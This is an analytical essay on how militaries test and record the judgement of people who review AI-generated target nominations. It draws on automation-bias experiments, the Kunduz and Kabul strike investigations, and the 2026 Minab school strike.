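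An instructor can mark a collateral damage estimate right or wrong because tables and a formula determine it. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) sets out five days of training, including 12 hours of practical exercises, followed by a 90-minute practical exam and a 60-minute written one. Students need 80% on each exam, and those who fail either must retake the whole course. The armed services, NATO and four allied countries teach from the same material, so a certificate from one school should mean much the same as one from another.

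An exam mark of 80% does not measure how often an analyst will make errors in the field. On an exam of 20 equally hard questions, a student who would get 75% of such questions right in the long run has a 41% chance of reaching the 80% pass mark, while one who would get 90% right has a 4% chance of failing. The 2015 edition of the rule partly makes up for this with a second stage, in which graduates had to learn their own office's tools and make accurate estimates under a certified analyst's supervision before they could work on real operations. Analysts who then went twelve months without making an estimate had to recertify. A central register recorded who held the qualification.

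The Joint Chiefs of Staff also had a technical group accredit software that estimates how buildings shield people from a blast, since common line-of-sight tools might not reproduce a weapon's effects accurately. In this field, the military checked the tool and the analyst separately, and analysts had to be tested even if the tool was accredited. The military does less to check that analysts can use the software. The current course includes one hour on an accredited program that automates the estimates, but students take it after the exams and aren't tested on it, because some schools lack the software.

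The accuracy of an estimate also depends on someone else having identified the target correctly. The 2015 edition reworded one of its basic questions to reflect that positive identification is not primarily this analyst's responsibility. If a building identified as an office block is really a hospital, the analyst may use the wrong number of people per 1,000 square feet, and the estimate would then be wrong even if the calculation was done correctly.

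### What the rules ask of a reviewer

Reviewers accept or reject a model's detections before either of these tasks begins, and a mistake at that stage spoils the work that follows. Yet public rules require less of these reviewers than of the people who do the later tasks. Neither the Pentagon's 2024 manual nor the British directive requires a reviewer to catch a minimum share of a model's errors, and public descriptions of the NGA's GREAT course mention no test of this ability. A command may set such a standard in a classified order or in its own training, where outsiders would not see it.

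Reviewers may well hold other qualifications. NGA's *GPC Program Handbook* (2025) describes 11 certification programmes for people who work with geospatial intelligence, each with its own exam. Working analysts help write the questions, and an outside body, the National Commission for Certifying Agencies, accredits the programmes. The scheme is based on the Department of Defense's *DoD Geospatial Intelligence (GEOINT) Accreditation and Certification* (2014), a manual last changed in 2020. Passing one of these exams shows knowledge of the profession, which surely helps an analyst spot a decoy, but it doesn't show how often the analyst will reject a false launcher after a model has drawn a box around it and given it a confidence score of 94%.

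The difference is understandable. A coordinate has one true value, and the collateral damage method has rules that somebody can learn in a week. Identifying a vehicle under netting takes judgement, and the examiners may not know the answer either. Reviewing a model's output is also a newer task, and often part of another job. But reviewers still need to be tested, even though the test is harder to write.

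### Three reviewers and one accredited model

Suppose an accredited model produces 1,000 target nominations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Three reviewers each check all 1,000. Each reviewer mistakenly rejects 45 (5%) of the right nominations and approves the other 855. The reviewers differ only in how many of the wrong nominations they catch.

| Wrong nominations caught | Wrong nominations accepted | Right nominations accepted | Share wrong among those accepted |
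|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |

In every row, the model has the same accreditation and a person has reviewed each nomination, but the third reviewer lets through nine times as many mistakes as the first. The third reviewer barely improves on the model's own 10% error rate and also rejects 45 real targets.

With *w* for the share of the model's nominations that are wrong, *c* for the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *r* for the share of right nominations that the reviewer rejects, the general relation is:

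share wrong after review = *w*(1 − *c*) / (*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*))

An accreditor who tests the model learns something about *w*, but the commander also needs *c* and *r*, which describe the reviewer. The 84% that analysts scored in the 18th Airborne Corps's evaluations can't be used as *c*, because recognising objects is a different task from catching a model's mistakes.

Reviewers' accuracy matters even more when the model makes more errors. If snow raises the share of wrong nominations from 10% to 40% and the reviewers are as accurate as before, 6.6% of the nominations the first reviewer accepts will be wrong, compared with 26% for the second and 39% for the third. A command that relied on the third reviewer would have almost no protection from the model's errors.

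A supervisor can't identify a weak reviewer by counting rejections. The best reviewer in the table rejects 135 nominations, 90 wrong ones and 45 correct ones. Someone who rejected 135 at random would have the same count but would catch only 13 or 14 of the wrong ones, and 10% of the remaining list would still be wrong. To tell the two reviewers apart, the supervisor has to know which of the rejected nominations were wrong.

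Improving a model can also make its reviewers less accurate, because people tend to miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, as happens in airport baggage screening. Suppose developers improve the model so that only 20 of its 1,000 nominations are wrong, but the first reviewer then catches half of the mistakes instead of 90%. Ten wrong nominations still get through, as many as before. Whether the effect is this large for imagery analysts has to be measured, and the developers' own tests can't measure it.

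### Experiments on people who receive advice from AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Two recent experiments are directly relevant to military identification, but their participants were members of the public or students rather than imagery analysts.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants practised deciding whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, then judged further cases. After giving a first answer, some received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers described this advice in ways meant to inspire more or less confidence, and measured how often people switched their answers.

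The participants who had done best in practice switched to the AI's answer about 20% of the time when the researchers described the AI confidently, and 16% of the time when they did not. Those who had done poorly switched at a fairly constant rate regardless of the description. So the more skilled participants paid some attention to how good the AI was supposed to be, while those who most needed to judge it did not. The difference of four percentage points is small, though, and switching is the right choice when the AI corrects a wrong answer.

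About 46% of participants agreed that AI was, on balance, more accurate than humans. The description of the particular algorithm made less difference to participants who had little trust in AI. Horowitz and Kahn also found that confidence in advice varied more when the advice came from a human than when it came from AI, especially after accounting for participants' confidence in their own ability.

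One experiment found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If training works the same way, a short course could move some military analysts from distrust to over-reliance. The experiment can't establish that, because it compared different people rather than the same people before and after a course. The result is still a good reason to test analysts after training rather than assume they have improved.

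In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. They briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which kind a particular image was and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They also felt more confident in a decision when the robot agreed with it.

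A simple calculation shows how random advice does this damage. Suppose a person's first answers are right 80% of the time, the adviser disagrees in half of all cases whether or not the person is right, and the person switches to the adviser's answer in 60% of the disagreements. In every 100 cases, the person loses 24 right answers and gains 6, so final accuracy falls to 62%. The losses exceed the gains because most of the person's first answers were right.

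Real targeting models are much better than random, so an analyst who defers to one will often end up with the correct answer. Deferring is dangerous when the model is wrong, which happens much less often with a good model than with the experiment's random adviser. The experiment is strong evidence that people will give up their own judgement on a question of life and death when they are unsure, but poor evidence for how many errors an analyst working with Maven would let through.

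### From lay participants to trained analysts

Unlike these participants, trained analysts know what a launcher looks like, can open last month's image of the same place, and can ask a colleague. A participant who has seen a picture only for a moment has little evidence to weigh against the machine's answer, so deferring to it may be sensible. The drone game relied on memory, but memory rarely limits an analyst who still has the image on the screen.

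Other differences could make analysts less accurate than survey participants. A participant judges only a handful of pictures, while an analyst may see thousands of a model's detections, most of them right, and learn that checking seldom changes anything. The analyst may also be tired, with a commander waiting and a queue that grows during each check. Participants in an online survey face none of this pressure, but they also don't face the consequences of a wrong answer, which could make them less careful than an analyst would be.

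The experiments show that the bias exists but give no reliable figure for its size in a targeting cell. The sound way to get one is to test analysts on their usual software, using cases with known answers. The Mystic Depot tender's comparison of people, AI and both together could supply such figures if its organisers kept each person's results and included enough cases in which the model is wrong with high confidence. If 2% of the model's nominations were mistakes and each analyst saw 100 nominations, the typical analyst would see only two mistakes, too few to separate skill from luck.

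### Scoring reviewers with known cases

Airports can test screeners while they work, using X-ray machines that insert a picture of a gun into the image of an ordinary suitcase and record whether the screener notices. A targeting cell could similarly test its analysts by adding some nominations known to be right and some known to be wrong to their queue, without telling them which cases are tests.

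The safeguards for planted test cases have to be much stricter than at an airport, where a false alarm delays a passenger by a few minutes. If a reviewer accepted a planted nomination, the software would have to remove it before anyone could add it to a target list. A fault in that step could put an invented target in front of a commander. A cautious unit would therefore keep the test cases in a separate practice queue that looks like the real one, although reviewers would then know that they are being tested.

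A modest number of planted errors can reveal a seriously weak reviewer. If one reviewer catches 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 70% to 97%. If another catches 10 of 20, it runs from about 30% to 70%, which is just enough to distinguish the two. Distinguishing a 90% reviewer from an 80% one takes about 200 planted errors each. If an analyst handles 60 nominations a shift and three are planted errors, reaching 20 takes seven shifts and reaching 200 takes 67. A unit could realistically identify and remove a much weaker reviewer, but it should not claim to rank the good ones.

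Reviewers who know about the scoring may try to beat it, most easily by rejecting more nominations. This raises the share of errors they catch without improving their judgement. To separate better judgement from a greater readiness to reject, psychologists use *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory. It compares how often a person objects when something is wrong with how often they object when nothing is. Under its usual assumptions, the second reviewer in the table, who catches half the errors and rejects 5% of the right nominations, could catch 90% of the errors by becoming more suspicious. But that reviewer would then reject about 36% of the right nominations, or 324 of 900. Including planted correct nominations in the score would reveal these mistaken rejections.

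Stopping reviewers from recognising the test cases is harder. Analysts who work on the same region every day may notice that a picture shows last year's crops or a building that has since burned down. Organisers can use recent cases, but the answers to those are the least certain. They can also alter real images, for example by adding a decoy, but this takes skilled work because reviewers will notice a clumsy alteration.

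Reviewers' accuracy scores should expire, as the collateral damage certificate does. Twelve months would be too long if developers release a new model every few weeks, because reviewers have learned to spot the old model's mistakes. A new version may confuse launchers with cranes, where the old one confused them with fuel tankers. Testing reviewers on a short set of planted cases after each substantive update would show whether they had noticed the change.

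### Second readings and their cost

A unit can also have a second analyst judge a random sample of nominations without seeing the first analyst's decisions, much as hospitals have two radiologists read the same scan. This method needs no planted cases and covers the real mix of easy and hard ones. The sample should include rejected nominations, since a reviewer can also do harm by dismissing a real launcher that later fires on troops.

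The rate at which two analysts disagree cannot be used as their error rate, because they may make the same mistakes. If each is wrong in 10% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 18% of cases and both be wrong in 1%. If instead the same decoys fool both of them in 8% of cases, and each makes separate mistakes in another 2%, they will disagree in only about 4% of cases. They will then look more reliable, although each is still wrong 10% of the time. A third analyst can settle the disagreements, but nobody re-examines the cases in which both analysts made the same mistake. The unit needs later evidence from another source to find those.

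Ideally, the second reader should not see the model's label either. Otherwise both analysts may agree because both deferred to the model. This takes longer, since the second reader has to work from the original image instead of glancing at a box the model has drawn.

Workload is a fair objection to a blind second reading, but the extra work is sometimes manageable. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer about a period of the Iran campaign in which American forces struck 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. A blind second reading of a tenth of them, at five minutes each, would have taken about 17 hours, or roughly two analyst shifts over the four days. A second reading of all 2,000 would have taken about 167 hours, or 21 shifts. Rereading the nominations that reviewers rejected would add to these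 totals, and difficult cases would need more than five minutes. Even so, a command that can staff a campaign of this size can probably spare two shifts to find out how often its reviewers are wrong.

A more serious problem is that scoring analysts can make them less candid. If a low score can end a career, analysts may pass hard cases to a colleague, avoid recording doubts, or defend a mistake they would otherwise have admitted. A partial remedy is to use planted cases mainly for private feedback and attach the consequences to a formal exam, much as the collateral damage schools separate daily quizzes from final exams. But a supervisor who learns from the private scores that someone catches only 10% of the errors can't leave that person approving targets. The unit could tell everyone in advance that only scores below a stated level will lead to retraining, and that it won't use the rest for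 promotion.

### Congress and the value of human approval

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body that holds hearings but does not write laws, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon or a command that uses Maven, the organisations that would hold any figures on reviewers.

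Their warning fits the calculation for the three reviewers, in which the third reviewer's approval adds almost nothing. Approval by the first reviewer is still useful, because that reviewer removes 90 of the 100 mistakes. To find out how much approval adds at a particular command, a member of Congress would have to ask for its reviewers' error rates.

Several senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June. Most would require training for commanders and operators, according to Just Security, but they offer little guidance on how to assess operators' competence. Adam Schiff's bill would require testers to study how people and machines interact in settings with a realistic civilian presence. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for further human review. That would help when a model is uncertain about an unusual image, but not when it assigns high confidence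 to a wrong answer. A bill from Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study whether working with AI improves or weakens people's own abilities. Such a study could show whether an analyst who catches 90% of errors this year still does so after two years of accepting a good model's output.

Elissa Slotkin's bill comes closest to requiring the missing measurement of reviewers' accuracy. It would make the Pentagon show that AI-enabled systems for the use of force have error rates no higher than those of trained human operators, which would require measuring how often those operators are wrong. But the Pentagon could use an average across operators, so a reviewer who catches only one mistake in ten could still be on duty.

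## Objections raised and overruled in targeting

A reviewer who spots a wrongly nominated target prevents a strike only if the people in charge agree to drop it. When American commanders ask intelligence agencies to vet a target, the agencies can formally record their disagreement. Many other doubts arise later and less formally. Two strikes that the American military investigated in detail, in Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021, show what can happen to such doubts. Investigators attributed neither strike to AI.

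### How agencies vote on a target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the vetting procedure in their 2016 standards for target development. That edition became public in November 2016 (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*), and a newer one may have replaced it. A command that wants a target vetted sends a request to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NGA and the National Security Agency, and can invite others. The reviewers check nine elements, including the target's location, its function and the sources behind the description.

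Each agency can concur, concur with comments, "nonconcur" or abstain. For a suspected missile launcher, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency might nonconcur because its analysts think the vehicle is a crane, while the National Security Agency abstains because it has no intercepted calls from the site. An agency that does not concur must give its reasons. Agencies vote only on whether the description is accurate, so they have to raise other concerns, such as a clinic next door, when the command validates the target.

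Votes and comments go into the military's target database, linked to the target's folder. If an agency doesn't reply, staff must not record an abstention and must tell the commander, or whoever has authority to validate the target, that they received no vote.

Vetting does not bind the commander, so the commander or a delegated senior officer can validate a target that an agency believes is misidentified. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the agencies should have another chance to raise their concerns before the attack, especially if much time has passed since validation. Staff must write a brief justification when they put a target on a list, but the 2016 standards do not expressly require the justification to address the agency's objection.

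They also do not appear to require anyone to check later which agency was right. After a strike, the command's intelligence and operations staff assess the damage to the target, how well the weapon worked, the harm to civilians and whether to attack again. They could do most of this without reconsidering what the target was. A damage report might correctly record that a bomb destroyed a building and stopped all activity there, even if the building was a bakery that had been mistaken for a command post.

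Vetting is also slow. Agencies normally have ten working days to respond, or 48 hours in urgent cases, and a session should cover about 20 targets. At that size, the 2,000 targets American forces struck in 96 hours in Iran would have needed 100 sessions, although agencies may have vetted many fixed sites before the war. According to POGO's *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, doctrine requires the same general standards of diligence for targets that appear suddenly, but a crew over such a target can't rely on a ten-day agency vote.

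### The questions that the Kunduz crew asked

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship destroyed the main building of a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. The army's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (Hickman, 2016) counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

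The Taliban had seized the city days earlier. Afghan troops planned to raid a government compound there, and an air controller with American special forces gave the gunship the compound's coordinates. The crew had taken off 69 minutes early, without the usual mission information. A communications system had failed on the way, and manoeuvres to avoid a threat from the ground had made it harder to locate targets precisely. The coordinates led the crew to the middle of a field, so they searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres away. This was the hospital, which the American ground force could not see.

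Hickman's summary describes at least seven requests for confirmation or clarification before the crew fired:

| What the crew asked | The controller's answer |
|---|---|
| Is this large compound the objective? | Yes, after the Afghans had confirmed it |
| What does the objective look like? | A walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate |
| Which side is the gate on? | The north |
| What does "soften the target" mean? | Destroy anything that might impede the Afghan troops |
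| Which rules of engagement allow this? | Collective self-defence |
| What should the crew attack first? | The building, then the people |
| Is the T-shaped building the right one? | The crew was clear to engage |

Between the first two questions, the aircraft moved directly overhead, where its sensors were more accurate, and a crew member entered the coordinates again. This time they led to a different compound, the real objective. The crew asked for a description to decide between the two, but it also fitted the hospital, their first choice, and they went back to that.

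A description helps only if it fits one place much better than the other. Suppose the crew had thought the compound at the coordinates was three times as likely as the hospital to be the objective. If the description fitted the hospital slightly better, by a ratio of 5 to 4, the odds would still have been 2.4 to 1 in favour of that compound.

The crew also had doubts about their instructions. One member told the others that the controller was "being very vague", and that he wasn't sure whether the order covered armed people or "just anybody". According to Air Force Times' *Pilots, crew of AC-130 gunship acknowledged confusion before striking Kunduz hospital* (2016), two crew members compared their understandings of "target of opportunity". The crew also made an observation about the people at the site, but it never reached the ground commander, and the military blacked out part of it in the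 published report.

Some press accounts go further than the official summary. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) describes a crew that did not believe it had the right building and an aircraft commander who "finally relented". The summary reports questions and one person's concern about vagueness, and concludes that the crew never knew they were firing at a hospital. It doesn't mention anyone refusing to fire or recommending against the strike. If the military had counted only formal objections that night, it would probably have found none.

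Each question went back to the ground force, which could not see the target and was relying on the Afghans' description. Checking the American no-strike database could have stopped the strike. The hospital had been listed there since October 2014, and the charity had sent its coordinates to several headquarters, but the crew did not compare the location with the list. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the crew sent the target's coordinates to headquarters at Bagram only a minute before firing. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said that headquarters had the hospital's coordinates and the list but did not notice the match.

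The first shots came at 2:08 a.m. The charity's staff began contacting American officials at 2:19, and the ground commander halted the strike at about 2:38, according to a summary by CENTCOM, the US command for the region.

Campbell approved five general recommendations, including reviewing every strike on a building afterwards and writing clearer procedures for targeting and for using the no-strike list. These could prevent a similar mistake, but none dealt with how to record or settle a crew's doubts. An objection is most useful when it reaches someone with different evidence, and this also applies to objections to a model's target nominations. If a reviewer doubts that a vehicle is a launcher, running the same model on the same image again will probably return the same label.

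### A person assigned to disagree

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a drone strike on a car killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The team behind the strike believed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing an attack for the Afghan branch of Islamic State. He worked for an American aid organisation. The Pentagon initially defended the strike before acknowledging its mistake on 17 September.

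In November 2021, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported that he had found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. The team had followed the car for about eight hours and mistook the driver's ordinary errands for preparations for an attack. Said told reporters that video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer could easily have missed this at the time.

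Said recommended giving someone the job of challenging the identification, a role often called a red team. His full report is classified, and his public findings do not describe an objection that a commander overruled. By his account, the team in Kabul did not doubt the identification enough. This differs from Kunduz, where people had doubts but raised them with the wrong people.

A person assigned to challenge the targeting team needs some independence, such as access to other sources or a chance to watch the video before hearing what the team suspects. The challenger also needs the authority to pause a strike, or at least to make the commander respond to the objection.

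Even a good challenger will often be wrong. Suppose that 5 of 100 nominations are mistaken, and that the challenger objects to 20, including 4 of the 5 mistaken ones. The other 16 objections are unfounded, and a commander who notices this might start to dismiss them all. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much harm waiting could do. If a drone can watch a parked vehicle for another hour, it is worth accepting 16 short delays to prevent four wrong strikes. In Kabul, the team thought an attack was imminent, so they expected that waiting could get people killed.

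### Why objections are hard to score

To find out how good an objector's judgement is, a military would have to know how often the objections were right. There are four possible outcomes, and some are much easier to observe than others:

| Decision on the objection | Was the objector right? | Result | Can the military normally observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | Yes | It avoids a wrong strike | Rarely, because few people investigate a place that nobody attacked |
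| Upheld | No | A real target escapes | Sometimes, for example if the launcher later fires |
| Overruled | Yes | It strikes the wrong thing | Sometimes, if survivors, journalists or investigators provide evidence |
| Overruled | No | It strikes a real target | Often, for example if stored missiles explode |

A strike can also destroy the evidence of what it hit. After a fire, it may be impossible to tell from above whether a wreck was a launcher or a lorry. The people who assess the result usually belong to the command that ordered the strike, and may see what they expected.

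These differences can make objectors look worse than they are. In an invented set of 100 objections, the commander upholds 40, of which 25 are right, and overrules 60, of which 15 are right. The objectors are therefore right 40 times out of 100. Now suppose that the military learns the truth in only some of these cases:

| Outcome | True number | Number the military can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld, objector right | 25 | 2 |
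| Upheld, objector wrong | 15 | 4 |
| Overruled, objector right | 15 | 3 |
| Overruled, objector wrong | 45 | 30 |

In the confirmed cases, the objectors were right 5 times out of 39 (13%). A commander who relied on those cases would greatly underestimate how often objectors are right. The commander could instead overestimate it if mistaken strikes became public while successful ones were hard to confirm.

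The Kunduz and Kabul strikes are unusual because outsiders could establish what had happened. The hospital's staff telephoned American officials during the attack, and reporters in Kabul could visit Ahmadi's family. Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the Kunduz investigation, interviewing more than 65 witnesses and gathering over 3,000 pages of evidence, according to a CENTCOM announcement. No military could investigate every disputed target this thoroughly.

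It could still investigate a random sample of targets, including targets that commanders had dropped. If a reviewer's objection stopped a strike on a suspected launcher, a drone could watch the vehicle to see whether it unloaded flour or raised a missile. Analysts outside the command could judge the results, preferably using evidence that the original team had not seen. Drones are scarce in war, so the sample would be small, but less biased than a set of cases discovered by chance.

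### What an accreditation file would need to contain

An official renewing a model's accreditation could learn a lot from the reviewers who rejected its nominations. For each rejection, the official would need a record of the model's version, the original image, the model's label and confidence score, and the reviewer's reason. If someone overruled the reviewer, the record would also need that person's name and reason. Later findings should include their source, and "unknown" should be an acceptable entry. The official would also need the number of nominations that reviewers accepted, to calculate the rejection rate.

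Suppose that version 4 of the launcher detector produces 1,000 nominations. Reviewers reject 80, and their superiors reinstate 30 of these. Later evidence shows that the reviewer was right in 5 of the 30 cases and wrong in 7, while the other 18 remain unknown. The share of overruled rejections that were right could therefore be anywhere from 17% (5 of 30) to 77% (23 of 30). The 42% rate among the settled cases (5 of 12) may not hold for all 30. If staff counted every unknown case as a successful strike, they would report 17%, the lowest possible figure.

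The reasons recorded for rejections are useful even when nobody learns whether the rejections were correct. If 32 of the 80 rejections give "fuel tanker" as the reason, compared with 6 of 80 for version 3, the developers should test the new version on fuel tankers. Something else, such as a convoy of tankers in the area, may explain the increase, but the pattern still justifies the test. The same applies to disagreement among the people who label test images.

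No published military regime appears to require all of this. American vetting comes close because it records votes and reasons, but it does so for each target rather than for each version of a model, and the votes come from outside agencies. The reviews that Campbell approved after Kunduz would cover only strikes that took place, so they would miss objections that prevented one. British rules encourage staff to raise concerns about AI but do not require a record of each disputed identification.

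The EU's AI Act, a civilian law, offers a partial model. It will require the logs of certain remote biometric identification systems, such as some facial recognition systems, to record who verified the results. An auditor could then find out who had accepted a wrong match. However, the act does not require anyone to determine later whether a rejected match was correct, and it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

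### Secrecy, delay and defensive objections

Secrecy is a good reason not to publish the details of such a file, as with the NGA's test results, but the command could still release totals, such as the number of rejections and the number its officers overruled. An agency may object to a target because of a source so sensitive that the agency can't explain its reasons to everyone with access to the database, but an accreditor with the right clearances could read the file.

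Commanders may also fear that investigators will use the record of an objection against them. A written warning followed by a strike on a hospital would be damaging evidence, so people have a motive not to write down their doubts. But the record can protect a commander if it shows that they considered the objection and had a sound reason to reject it.

The delay would probably be small on average. If each of the 80 rejections took 30 seconds to log and each of the 30 overrides took two minutes, the total would be 100 minutes, or six seconds per nomination across all 1,000. But the two-minute delays would come in the disputed cases, perhaps while a launcher was about to fire at troops. In urgent cases, the commander could give the reason aloud and staff could write it down later. The Kunduz investigators could reconstruct much of what the crew had asked and doubted from the gunship's video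 and audio, which required no paperwork from the crew.

Defensive objections are harder to deal with. If reviewers expect to be blamed for every wrong strike they accept, they may object to anything uncertain. Agencies could do the same by adding vague comments to their votes. Suppose a reviewer objects to 500 of 1,000 nominations, including 45 of the 50 wrong ones. The reviewer has caught 90% of the mistakes, but 455 of the 500 objections are unfounded, and the commander can't tell which ones deserve attention. Requiring a specific reason would help, because "the vehicle has a crane arm" is easier to check than "low confidence". Planted test cases would also help if they include correct nominations.

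## The Minab school strike and errors outside the model

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound in Minab, in southern Iran, and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school that the database still listed as part of the Guard's facilities. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

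### The strike and the inquiries

Other counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and Amnesty International reported 156 deaths, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed its figures (Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026)). An early legal analysis in Just Security reported three missiles instead of two.

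The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. But Stewart and Ali reported within days, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Officials later told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff had known within hours. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he would accept the results of the inquiry, according to The Business Standard's *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*. At a hearing in May, Representative Adam Smith told Admiral Cooper that the military used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly, according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*.

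On 13 March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. Its staff interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials said the main report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

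A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It judged that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission presumably had no access to American targeting records, so almost everything public about how the school became a target comes from unnamed American officials.

### Whether AI took part in choosing the target

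Officials involved in the internal investigation told Bloomberg that staff fed the site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven along with other potential targets, and that it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Their account is more direct evidence than Central Command's use of Maven and its chatbot elsewhere in the campaign, which does not show that either handled this target. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists and check them against an operation's objectives, but with Maven they did much of this work in several minutes.

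If the officials are right, AI-enabled software was used in selecting the school, but that does not necessarily mean an AI model mistook the school for a base. Intelligence staff had classified the site as military years earlier, and the published accounts do not describe a computer vision model labelling the building or a chatbot recommending it. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and some of its functions are probably ordinary searches and maps. A language model may have ranked the site highly, or an officer may have filtered a list for naval facilities. Testing the language model would be relevant only if it had ranked the site.

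The officials also said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but its statement is compatible with the officials' account, because they described misplaced expectations, not a malfunction. The Straits Times also lists over-reliance on AI among the causes, but its report draws on the same Bloomberg investigation and is not independent confirmation.

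A CNN report in July put more weight on decisions by senior commanders. According to Straight Arrow News, the old intelligence came from two databases, one of which, MARS, uses AI and is meant to eventually replace the other. MARS's use of AI is not evidence that AI wrote or changed the school's entry.

### An entry that had gone out of date

The evidence that the record was wrong is much stronger. In March, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information about the neighbouring base. The New York Times (2026) described the same error and traced the data to the Defense Intelligence Agency. Reuters also reported that old targeting data might be to blame. These reports rely on people who knew about the same preliminary inquiry, so they are not independent.

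Satellite images, however, are independent evidence. In 2013, the school and the base were part of one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In December 2025, dozens of people appeared to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's Romanian summary of CNN's report.

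The entry may well have been right when someone wrote it, but by 2026 it had been wrong for years, although the location was still correct. The school was the direct target of a precision strike, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, so an analyst certified to measure coordinates could have measured them perfectly.

The remaining disagreements are mostly about history and blame. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that it was unclear exactly when the school opened. The journalist who spoke to Fox News claimed that it served the children of the Guard's sailors and showed how Iran uses civilians as shields. If true, that could affect how Iran's conduct is judged, but sailors' children are civilians and their school is not a naval facility. Human Rights Watch (2026) rejected the idea that the findings described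 a "blameless mistake", because attackers must take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians.

### Whether a reviewer could have caught the error

A careful analyst with a recent image probably could have recognized the school. The Asser Institute argues that the site "unmistakably presented as a school", and at least one analyst had noticed the changes to the site seven years before the strike. But hindsight makes recognizing the school look easier than it was, since a reviewer who has just read "naval facility" may take a football pitch for the sailors' sports ground. The Pentagon could measure the label's effect by showing the image to analysts who don't know the case, half with the old label and half without.

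CNN's sources also said that the platform for developing targets itself had alerts for records that needed checking again, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). A senior officer had to approve a flagged record before staff could add it to the target list, Antena 3 reported. Three sources said that commanders approved some of these targets anyway. Two of them said that commanders did this to save time and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. This implies that the school's own record carried a warning, although the published summaries do not quote one.

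The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile. If the system displayed warnings, it is odd that some personnel were still waiting for Maven to flag old data. Senior officers may have cleared the warnings early, so that people who worked on the list later never saw them. A later reviewer could then have assumed that a record without a warning was current. The Pentagon's report could settle this by showing what was on each person's screen.

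Analysts were also short of time. They had thousands of target records to update and began with mobile targets and those that most threatened American forces, which was a reasonable way to protect the troops. But a strike based on an outdated record of a mobile launcher will often hit empty ground, while a strike based on an outdated record of a building hits whoever uses the building now. Ranking the records by how much harm a mistake could do to civilians would have given fixed buildings higher priority.

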